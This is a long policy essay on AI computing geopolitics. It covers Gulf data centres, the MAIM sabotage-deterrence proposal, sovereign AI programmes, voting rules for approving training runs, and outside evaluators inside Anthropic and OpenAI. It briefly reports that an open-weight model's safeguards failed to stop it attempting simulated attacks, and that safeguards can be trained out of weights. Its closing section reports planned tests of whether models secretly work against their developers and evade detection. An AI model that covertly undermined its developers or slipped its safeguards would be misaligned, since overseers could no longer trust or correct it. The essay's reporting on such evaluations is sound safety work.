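Brookings counts inference for research among the most sensitive work, so a rule that confined training to the United States but allowed all inference abroad would leave the newest models exposed. Inference for customers is more natural to place abroad, but running a leading closed model there also puts its weights there. A developer could keep its best model at home and send a smaller, older one to riskier countries, but the customers using it would get a worse service.

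The United States already attaches conditions to the chip exports it allows. A rule of July 2026 let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced American chips without a licence, but only until 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). The rule does not define what becoming American would involve. The UAE has also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. Such terms may keep chips and models out of Chinese hands, but they do not protect the machines from drones, and Brookings points out that no agreement with a host country can guarantee the machines' physical safety.

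If American developers came to rely on Gulf sites, the host states could use that reliance in a diplomatic dispute, and the United States might have to defend the sites in a war. Many other countries already depend on American sites in the same way. Some customers in the Gulf now want what The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls a "digital embassy", a service that can move to another country while keeping its sovereign status. Moving would help the service survive an attack, provided the second country had the necessary chips and its government agreed.

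### Deterrence by sabotage

Although owners usually want their data centres to survive an attack, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the ability of rival states to disable one another's AI projects could help to keep the peace. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

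A state that built superintelligence first might be able to dominate the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop any project that comes close to building it. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. If every state expects this response, none gains much by racing for dominance. One proposal for keeping this arrangement stable is to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI.

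A simple calculation shows why the number of sites matters. Let V be what a state gains if its project succeeds, C what it loses if rivals stop it, and q the chance that they do. If staying out of the race is worth zero, the threat deters the state when

q > V / (V + C)

If a project would gain four times as much from success as it would lose from failure, the threat of sabotage deters it only if q, the chance that rivals stop it, is above 80%. Suppose rivals have a 95% chance of detecting the project and a 90% chance of disabling any one site. If the project uses one site, q is about 86%, so the threat deters it. Dispersal weakens deterrence only if the project has spare capacity. If the project can continue at any of five sites, rivals must disable all five, and q falls to 0.95 × 0.9⁵, or 56%. But if the training run needs all five sites at once, disabling one is enough, and dispersal makes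 sabotage easier. Air defences or deep bunkers could also lower q by making each site harder to disable.

Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot see their rivals' progress clearly enough. Satellites can find a large building but cannot show what its chips are calculating, and a better algorithm may leave no trace. A government might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfect surveillance, because a good chance of discovery gives a state reason to hold back. This is true in the calculation above, though the chance of discovery must be very high when the prize is large.

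The nuclear comparison is also weaker than the name suggests, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary. Under MAIM, states threaten to attack a rival to prevent it from gaining a capability, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Leaders who fear that a rival's project will soon be too advanced or too well protected to stop may strike early, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a much larger war. The proposal's answer is to start with covert measures and set the rules in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the alternatives are worse, since an unrestrained race also gives frightened governments reasons to attack. This is a stronger argument for talks between rivals than for believing that they could control an exchange of sabotage once it had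 begun.

The war in the Gulf provides some evidence about the physical part of the proposal. In April, Iranian forces published a map of Stargate UAE's location, which was meant to be secret, and two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location to Reuters. Cheap drones disabled data centres for months, but Careem was running again within a day, and Iran's threats did not stop the construction of new sites. The comparison is only rough, because Iran was trying to punish American allies, not to halt a particular AI project. It suggests that destroying one building would do little lasting harm to a developer with chips elsewhere.

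Supporters of MAIM can point out that a frontier project cannot be hidden quickly, because its power plants and cooling systems are large and rivals could watch a bunker being built for it over years. But rivals watching the construction would also see when their chance to attack was running out. The measures now under discussion in the UAE would make the country's AI services more reliable, but would also give any state that relied on sabotage for its security a reason to act before the work was finished.

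## What countries without frontier computing can do

Most governments have neither a frontier developer nor enough machines to train a frontier model. The American order of June 2026, which cut off Anthropic's newest models for 18 days, showed them that a foreign supplier can stop serving them overnight. Their five main options for preparing are to train frontier models at home, build only enough capacity to run models, keep open-weight models in reserve, pool computing with other countries, and negotiate guaranteed access to foreign systems. Most countries that prepare combine two or three of these.

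### What would still run

Suppose that American AI developers, cloud companies and chip designers all stopped serving one country tomorrow. No American ally has faced anything this harsh, but the scenario shows each kind of dependence. A developer's refusal would take effect at once, while a chip designer's would take years to matter because owners usually replace chips only every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The table shows what the country would have left under each option. The training and inference costs are rough order-of-magnitude estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski.

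| Option | Cost | After a day | After a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train frontier models at home | Over $1 billion per training run by 2027, and rising | Everything | The same model, now behind the leaders | An old model on worn-out chips, unless the country finds another chip supplier |
| Domestic inference only | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Every model whose weights the country holds | The same models, with few spare parts | Part of the cluster |
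| Open-weight fallback | Little beyond the machines to run it | The fallback, if staff have tested it | The fallback, plus any newer open models | Whatever others still publish, on old chips |
| Pooled computing | Tens of billions of dollars, shared, for a frontier effort | The shared model, if the host country cooperates | The same | The same chip problem, with more bargaining power |
| Guaranteed access | Political concessions | Nothing, if the supplier breaks its promise | Nothing | Nothing |

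A country with contracts on several cloud platforms can still depend on a single AI developer. In June, customers who used Anthropic's models through different cloud platforms all lost access at the same time, because the order applied to the developer, not the platforms.

### The Sovereign AI Index

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps the fullest record of what governments are building, the Sovereign AI Index. It covers projects since 2023 outside the United States and China. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a project qualifies if a government backs it, explicitly ties it to national strategic interests and puts significant public money into domestic compute, models or data. The researchers record each project's partners, suppliers and budget as far as these are public.

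The first edition, of April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's authors. About 70% of the infrastructure and model projects had at least one foreign partner, and four fifths of those involved an American company. American companies were therefore involved in roughly 55% of the projects that governments described as steps towards self-reliance.

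By the August update the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries, and the share with a foreign partner had fallen to 63%. About half of the projects added since January named no foreign partner. Governments may be becoming more independent, or some may not have named their suppliers yet. For example, a planned Spanish health computing centre lists only Spanish and EU partners and does not specify whose chips it will use. Nvidia's share of the infrastructure projects also fell, from 52% in the April edition, a figure the Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes, to 45% in the August one. Both numbers are minimums because many entries give no chip supplier. CNAS finds it hard to envision any sovereign computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

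The index counts every project equally, so a cluster at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million counts as much as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "Sovereign AI Cloud". Budget totals are also unreliable, because the published sums mix money already spent with announced funding that may never be spent. By these figures, the UAE and Japan account for nearly two thirds of all disclosed investment, and outside the ten biggest spenders a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

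### Training a model at home

A country that trains its own model holds the weights, so no foreign developer can withdraw it. Few countries can afford to do this at the frontier. If a training run costs $1 billion in 2027, the equivalent run in 2030 will cost nearly $14 billion at the lower of the two growth rates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a factor of 2.4 a year. They conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability.

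Some governments pay for smaller models trained from scratch. These make up about 40% of the model projects in the index, and their number has roughly doubled every year, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). About two thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, which is a fortieth of the number in the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.

One of the larger examples is A.X K1, which a consortium led by SK Telecom built for the South Korean government's programme in 2025. It has 519 billion weights but uses only 33 billion of them for each token. The consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, with up to 1,536 Nvidia chips working for 73 days. Training takes about six operations for each weight in use and each token, so the total was roughly

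6 × (33 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

Training A.X K1 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ that the American rule of January 2025 used to identify the most advanced models. Because the consortium published the weights, Koreans could go on using the model even if the United States refused to supply them. They would struggle to train a much better successor, because the consortium trained A.X K1 on Nvidia chips.

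A weaker model can still be good enough for a particular job. Switzerland trained a model called Apertus from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than a version of Meta's Llama, although Apertus is well below the frontier. The canton gave up general ability in exchange for control, which seems a good choice for translation but would be a bad one for finding software flaws before attackers do.

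### Running models at home

Inference needs far fewer chips than frontier training. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends running it on at least 64 linked chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 to 5 billion, or up to $50,000 per chip. At that price, the machines for one copy cost

64 × $50,000 = $3.2 million

One copy of a model can serve many people at once, but a national health service would need many copies, plus spare machines for busy hours. Computing capacity on that scale costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language adds only a few million.

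Britain has taken roughly this course. It committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030. Within a year of the plan's launch in January 2025, its public AI capacity had risen from about 2 to 21 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second). The largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski think the investment lets Britain run and test models and train national ones, but it didn't help British users of Fable in June.

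Domestic computers protect a country only if it also has at least one model that it can run on them without anyone's permission. A government might license a closed American model and install it in a national data centre, but the developer could stop the updates and perhaps end the licence.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Once a government has downloaded an open-weight model, no other government can switch it off. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) argues that open models offer middle powers a third way, because these countries can study and adapt a shared model without building every layer themselves. Many governments have done this. Of the 40 model projects in the April index that disclosed how they were built, 19 adapted an open-weight model and 4 combined that with training from scratch.

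This fallback is weaker than the closed models it would replace. In the British and American tests of July 2026, Kimi K3 got about halfway through a simulated attack on average, while the best closed models, with some safeguards switched off, nearly completed it. Open-weight models are improving. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test involving software weaknesses, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, but this was a single test of 41 tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The gap matters less for much of defenders' everyday work, such as sorting through computer logs and deciding which repairs to make first.

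Anyone who has a model's weights can train out its safeguards, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the testers' attacks. A country that loses access to frontier models could therefore face attackers who use the same open-weight model as its defenders, or a better model that has been stolen or jailbroken. The country could not prevent this by refusing to keep an open-weight fallback, because attackers can download the model anyway.

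The supply of new open-weight models depends on governments too. China could forbid its developers to publish them. In July, reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models led to a public dispute. An association writing for 179 founders and member companies asked officials to regulate dangerous uses and users rather than publication. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite to officials that week. If Washington also decided which Chinese models its allies may use, it could cut an ally off from both its main supplier and its fallback.

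Most governments build on American models. Of the 25 projects in the August index that name their base model, 14 use Llama. Chinese models, which were largely absent before 2025, now appear in six countries, including the UAE, Egypt and Singapore. Using both American and Chinese models reduces the risk that one government's decision will end a country's supply of new versions.

The weights also have to be on machines that the country controls, because access through a foreign hosting service can be lost as quickly as access to a closed model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights locally, keeping enough chips to serve them, and regularly practising the switch to the fallback model. For important services, they also recommend a second commercial supplier, preferably from the other producer country. In a June memorandum, the US president similarly told the country's national security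 agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

### The UAE

The UAE has spent the most on a close partnership with the United States. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It produced the Falcon family of open-weight models and is building the first phase of the planned 5-gigawatt campus with OpenAI and other American companies. In return for the partnership, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

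The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud shows what this partnership provides. The emirate's government sponsors it, Oracle operates it, and it has more than 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. At $50,000 per chip, 4,000 would cost $200 million. Most of the $3.54 billion budget must therefore pay for something else, so the budget is a poor guide to how much computing Abu Dhabi is getting. The system keeps government data inside the emirate, which protects it from some foreign searches. If Oracle withdrew its staff and software, Abu Dhabi would still have the building and the chips, but local engineers would have to rebuild much of the service before it worked again.

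After a refusal, the UAE would still have the Falcon weights and any machines that Emirati staff can run alone. Getting new chips could become a problem much sooner than in five years, because G42's licence exemption ends in April 2027 unless G42 becomes American. The UAE's main protection is that American companies would lose a great deal of money and computing if the partnership broke down.

### The European Union

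The EU wants European consortia to own its large clusters. According to Sada El-Balad's *ماكرون يدعو أوروبا لتوفير الحوسبة والتمويل اللازمين لمنافسة عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the EU launched a plan in July 2026 for at least seven AI gigafactories, up from the four or five it had first promised. The plan includes up to €10 billion from the EU and its member states, which the EU hopes will attract about €20 billion of private money. In December, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen still said only that the Commission wanted to promote the seven sites.

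The money may not be enough for seven sites of the original size, about 100,000 chips each. The Amsterdam company Nebius plans to spend €8 billion on a 240-megawatt AI data centre in Béthune, in northern France, according to IO+'s *France and the Netherlands want EU to build its own AI hardware* (2026). A cluster of 100,000 recent Nvidia chips needs a little over 200 megawatts. If the Béthune price includes the chips, such a cluster costs about

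€8 billion × 200/240 ≈ €6.7 billion

Seven European data centres would cost €47 billion, so the planned €30 billion would pay for four or five. All seven together would hold about 700,000 chips, while the American company SpaceXAI already has some 550,000 at its Colossus 2 site and plans to reach a million.

European leaders accept that they are far behind. Von der Leyen said in December that the EU had only 5% of the world's computing capacity, as Diario Libre's *Ocho gigantes industriales europeos unen fuerzas para acelerar el desarrollo* (2026) reports. President Emmanuel Macron backed a European technology fund of €50 billion, and eight large companies, including ASML, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, promised joint projects in computing and chip design. Macron acknowledged that these projects had no timetable or budget yet, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend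 on the US and China* (2026). According to his figures in enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026), his government has set aside 25 gigawatts of electrical capacity for data centres in France, but only 0.9 gigawatts was installed at the end of 2025.

A day after a refusal, the gigafactories should do better than the Emirati cloud, because European staff would run them and they could run Mistral's models. Five years later, they would have the same shortage of new chips. Macron said in December that it was very hard to make progress without TSMC and Nvidia, and he wants long-term contracts with both (ABC Color's *Macron pide a líderes europeos "más fondos públicos" a la IA* (2026) quotes him). European companies are preparing a server that uses a French processor and a Dutch AI chip, but one server design is far from enough to replace Nvidia. Europe's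 best protection for now is probably ASML, the Dutch company that is the leading maker of machines for printing advanced chips. Nvidia's chips depend on those machines, so an American government that cut Europe off would have to consider what Europe might withhold in return.

### India

India concentrates on using AI in its own languages and public services. By mid-2026 it had 11 projects in the index, more than any other country, and it is one of the few places with working programmes for computing, models and data. It added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of the year, including one of the country's largest AI clusters. Its developers presented the models Sarvam and Param2 at a summit in Delhi in February. Health and education services already use Sarvam's models, which are trained on Indian languages. Foreign help is important here too, since the UAE paid for a supercomputer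 in India that uses American chips.

The Indian government has also offered a 20-year tax holiday to foreign data centre operators that serve customers worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the tax holiday could save the owner of a 100-megawatt centre over half a billion dollars. The owner would gain about as much by opening a year earlier, so faster permits might attract the same investment at much less cost to the public. Building in India can be very slow. The company Colt took six years to go from buying land in Mumbai to running a data centre of that size.

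After a refusal, the Indian language models would keep working on domestic machines, and the services that use them would be little affected at first. India could close or seize the foreign-owned centres, but they would be less useful because they serve customers elsewhere with models that belong to the centres' owners or tenants. The tax holiday brings India investment and some bargaining power. It adds to sovereign compute only if the operators must reserve part of their capacity for Indian use and train local staff to run it.

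### France's proposal to pool computing

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Macron went beyond national programmes and called for a coalition of independent countries that do not want to become vassals of the United States or China. Its members would pool computing power and investment to develop an open-source frontier model that all of them could use, according to Interfax's *Макрон предостерег от монополии США и Китая на ИИ*. A few hours earlier President Trump had rejected global regulation of AI in his own speech, according to Calea Europeană's *Macron îndeamnă lumea să "rămână fermă" în fața "legii junglei"* (2026).

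*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025 by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several European institutions, had already set out a more detailed version of the idea. It argues that Europe and other "bridge powers" could probably produce frontier models within a few years by coordinating the computing they have, plan or could obtain, although keeping up afterwards would probably require much more investment. It also points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This overstates the available talent, because someone born in Canada who has worked in California for twenty years counts among the 87.

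The first part of the claim is plausible, since a single gigafactory could perform the 10²⁶ operations for one large model in about a month. Competing year after year is much harder. OpenAI alone used an estimated 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, two or three times the share von der Leyen gives for the whole EU. American companies own much of the computing in the potential member countries and would have no obligation to lend it to a rival.

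Pooling would avoid paying for the same research many times, and an open model would leave every member with a copy if the coalition broke up. Members would still need American chips. They would also have to agree on a site, and on what to do if the model turned out to be dangerous to publish. The second question could divide them badly, since openness is what would make the model useful to countries that fear being cut off.

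Political support for the plan may not last. This was Macron's last speech to the assembly before he leaves office, and no other government announced a contribution with him. In December he told a conference in Paris that if Europe was to have a frontier model, it would come from Mistral. A French company could build a shared model, but its partners would want to know why they should fund a French national champion.

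### Carnegie's coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment propose an informal coalition of democracies led by the United States. Its members would approve one another's data centres faster, invest together in scarce materials, research AI safety jointly and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. The other members would contribute what the United States lacks. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has a cool climate, and Japan and the Netherlands make the machines for producing chips.

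They see a strong need for this outside the United States. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI cluster in operation.

The paper claims that hosting even a small part of the world's computing would give a country influence over others. It compares hosts of AI data centres with the oil exporters of OPEC, and argues that a single-digit share of world supply would probably be enough to do real harm if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. This is reasonable for a sudden shutdown, because demand for chips exceeds supply and customers who lost 5% of the world's computing would have trouble replacing it.

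The effect would not last as long as that of an oil embargo. If the world's stock of AI computing triples every year, as it did in 2025, it grows by 5% in about 16 days. The host country would lose tax revenue and probably all future investment, and the United States could respond by refusing to supply it with chips. A host has more influence over one company than over the whole market. If a developer used 12% of the world's computing and had a quarter of that in one country, the country would hold only 3% of the world total but could badly disrupt the developer's work.

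Carnegie's plan protects its members against China, power shortages and excessive reliance on the Gulf, but offers little protection if the United States refuses service. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that allies have reason to worry about American reliability, but consider American technology and money indispensable. The French proposal takes the opposite position. A government that thinks an American refusal unlikely will get more computing for its money from Carnegie's coalition. If it takes the June order as a warning, it would have to pay more for less computing to reduce its dependence on the United States.

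Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match either of the two leading countries across every layer of AI and should not cut off valuable partnerships, but that they need enough capacity to preserve a choice.

### Promises of access

Negotiation is the only option that can give a country without frontier developers access to the newest models. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that dependent states ask for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and compensation if the supplier breaks the agreement. Governments make similar arrangements for energy and weapons. Even if the supplier withdrew, 90 days' notice would give hospitals and banks time to move to a fallback.

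The US government already has a programme through which it could offer such terms. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies compete for federal support to sell complete packages of chips, cloud services and models abroad (CNAS, *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution*, 2026). The buyers decide how to configure the AI and which rules govern its use, but the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or control, even in facilities built abroad (Lawfare, *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, 2026).

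A promise of access depends on the supplier's reasons to keep it. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to object to restrictions, but in June the US government overrode Anthropic's commercial interests within hours. A country that can withhold something in return, such as ASML's machines or access to a large market, can expect its agreement to last longer. Small countries could negotiate together, which costs far less than training a model together.

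### The case against national programmes

Many national programmes may never deliver what they promise. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds a large gap between governments' ambitions and their ability to carry them out, because many projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. Forty per cent of the countries in the CNAS index have only one project. Woodward and Rogoyski, who favour some domestic capacity, say that a country with a tight budget would almost certainly gain more security today by fixing weaknesses in its computer systems than by training models.

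Separate programmes duplicate spare capacity. Suppose that each of ten countries needs 1,000 chips on an ordinary day and 3,000 in an emergency. If each prepares alone, together they need 30,000 chips, most of which usually sit idle. If they share a reserve large enough for two emergencies at once, they need 14,000. However, a shared reserve is useless to a country if the host refuses to release it, so governments that have lost faith in a foreign supplier may prefer to pay for the idle chips.

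Unnecessary data centres also waste electricity and water, and how much they waste depends mostly on what a country builds. A machine like Isambard-AI uses about 44 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. A 5-gigawatt campus running at full power uses a thousand times as much, more than London does. Governments in a hurry may also rely on polluting gas turbines. These harms are a strong objection to every country training frontier models, but a weak one to modest inference clusters, particularly if the clusters replace machines that users would otherwise rent abroad.

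Countries that build computing at home often still depend on foreign companies, but at a different layer. CNAS makes this point about national data centres that governments build to escape American cloud companies but fill with American chips. Depending on foreign chips may still be preferable, because a cloud company can stop its service in an afternoon, whereas a customer has several years to respond if a chip designer refuses to supply it. The objection is much stronger when a government buys a "sovereign" cloud that a foreign company operates, because that company could also stop the service in an afternoon.

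National control also gives governments more power over their own citizens. A state that runs the country's main AI system can record what people ask it, or train it to avoid subjects that embarrass the government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that AI also makes surveillance cheaper. An outside developer sometimes refuses to help, as Anthropic did when it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but a government with its own model weights and chips doesn't need a developer's consent.

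Foreign ownership of computing doesn't reliably protect people from surveillance by their own government, because many suppliers will sell to any government that pays. Domestic law can protect them better. A country can have its own machines in case foreign suppliers refuse service, and still prevent its police and ministers from reading what people type. For example, it can give the machines to an independent operator and require a court order for access to users' data. The new cluster in Cape Town belongs to a university, which plans to share it with researchers at other African institutions.

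## Shared control over concentrated computing

Countries that pool their computing still have to put the machines on somebody's territory. Several proposals therefore leave the machines where they are and share the decisions about them. Foreign partners could vote on what a project does, own part of it, approve its largest training runs or inspect its work.

Forethought doubts that such checks would hold inside a single AGI project. A charter could forbid the project from making money, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. But the project's leaders could go back on these rules more easily than they could escape competition, and Forethought asks what would stop them once the project had become very powerful. Partners in a project based in a foreign country have to ask the same question about the host government.

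### CERN and Intelsat

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, runs machines that most of its members could not afford alone. Under its 1953 convention, each member state has one vote in the governing council, however much it pays. The council decides ordinary matters by simple majority, but it needs a two-thirds majority to approve the budget and unanimity to admit a new member. The laboratory straddles the French-Swiss border, and both countries have agreed that their police may not enter without the director-general's permission.

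These rules suit research whose results everyone may use. The convention bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results, so a host that seized the laboratory would gain tunnels and magnets but few secrets. An AI project's most valuable product would be a set of weights, which it might well want to keep secret. The country with the machines would also be reluctant to accept equal votes, because in a project with 25 members, a state that contributed 72% of the computing would have 4% of the votes.

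Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, gave more votes to members that invested more. When it began in 1964, the American company Comsat held 61% of the votes and also managed the system. On important questions, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat could block any such decision but could not pass one without support from other members. Permanent rules in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the network and limited any one governor to 40% of the votes on the board. A major decision then needed the support of either four governors with two thirds of the votes between them or all but three of the governors.

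A governor with 40% could block a proposal under the first route, since the rest had only 60%, but needed three allies to block it under the second. The United States might accept something like this for AI, because the largest contributor has a great deal of influence but can't act alone. Intelsat also started quickly, launching its first satellite eight months after the interim agreement, while the permanent rules took another eight years.

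Members' votes in Intelsat did not help them when they needed something only the United States could supply. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch two Franco-German satellites, called Symphonie, on condition that they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments responded by developing their own rocket, Ariane. Members of an AI consortium would similarly depend on outside suppliers for chips, which would be harder to replace than a rocket.

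### Shares for the whole world

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) suggests another approach. Companies would develop AGI, as they do now, but people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. The host government would still tax and regulate the companies, and would promise to respect foreign investors' rights. This approach would use existing company law and stock exchanges and need no new international organisation, so it could begin sooner than a joint project modelled on CERN.

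Foreign shareholders would have less reason to sabotage the project or race against it, because they would profit from its success. The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this might reduce the risk. With two teams whose capabilities are public, halving the enmity between them lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. However, the model assumes that each team's own attitude changes, and a Chinese pension fund's shares in an American project would not necessarily change the attitude of a Chinese general.

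Richer countries can also buy more shares, so the poorest would get very little. A government that bought 0.5% of a company would receive $5 billion a year if the company ever paid out $1 trillion a year, but many governments could not afford the purchase. Owning shares does not always bring control, either. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its shares, because his carry extra votes. Investors in other developers could be outvoted in the same way.

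Even with a majority of the votes, foreigners would control only the company. The American order of June 2026 would have cut off Anthropic's foreign customers just as quickly if foreigners had owned every share. Open investment is therefore a better way to share the profits of AI than to share decisions about it. It could still restrain the host country a little, since a government that wants foreign money for the next data centre has to treat current investors well.

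### Three votes out of five

A more direct way to share decisions is to require several parties to approve each large training run before it starts. Suppose there are five: the host government, the developer, two foreign governments and an international inspectorate. Each has a 10% chance of being "captured", meaning that someone who wants a harmful run has bribed, threatened or taken over the people who vote. If the five are independent and any three can approve a run, the chance that at least three are captured is

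10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or 0.9%, compared with 10% if one party decides alone. (The 10 is the number of ways to pick three parties out of five, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick four.)

Requiring all five to agree would lower the risk to 0.001%, but it would stop many good uses. If each party wrongly refuses a good use 20% of the time, a unanimity rule blocks it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The three-of-five rule blocks it only 5.8% of the time, because at least three parties have to make the same mistake.

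Both results assume that the parties are independent, which parties with common interests are not. The table shows what happens if some of them always vote together, or if half of each party's risk comes from a cause that affects all five at once. For example, all five might rely on the same mistaken safety report or on advice from the same compromised AI system.

| Rule | Harmful use approved | Good use blocked |
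|---|---|---|
| One party decides | 10% | 20% |
| Three of five, all independent | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Three of five, two always vote together | 2.8% | 10% |
| Three of five, half of each risk shared by all | 5.1% | 11% |
| Three of five, three always vote together | 10% | 20% |
| All five, all independent | 0.001% | 67% |
| All five, half of each risk shared by all | 5.0% | 50% |

If three voters act as a bloc, the decision is again made by one party. Even a bloc of two triples the risk of capture, and the host government and a developer it regulates could easily form one. If the voters share half their risk, unanimity also loses most of its safety advantage over a majority. The choice of voters therefore matters at least as much as the number of votes required. Two allies with the same military commitments add less protection than one ally and one neutral state, though the neutral state may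 be harder to persuade.

These calculations are also a reason to keep votes rare. If the five parties had to reapprove a project every week, and each wrongly refused 20% of the time, the chance of the project stopping at least once in a year would be about 96% (1 − 0.942⁵²). If renewals were routine and each party failed to sign only 1% of the time, that chance would fall to about 0.05%. A sensible charter would reserve votes for new kinds of work and make routine renewals nearly automatic.

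Approval before training also leaves later decisions open. Five governments might approve a model for medical research and then learn that the host's army was using it, so they would need separate votes on release and on military use. They would also have to keep redefining a "large" run, because the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, developers could after three years match a model trained at that limit using about 4 × 10²⁴, and the new model would not need approval.

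### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders cannot vote sensibly on a training run if only the developer knows what happened in the previous one. In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

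The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, comes much closer to the pledge. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

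Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators at the lowest need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of one of Anthropic's risk reports, started at that level.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR can publish a warning but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

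METR published its first results under this arrangement on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This public disagreement is good evidence that the evaluators could reach their own conclusions.

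However, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR also assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions on risk freely and list what was missing. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave a foreign minister who reads the report with little explanation of how METR reached its conclusions.

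OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will check OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

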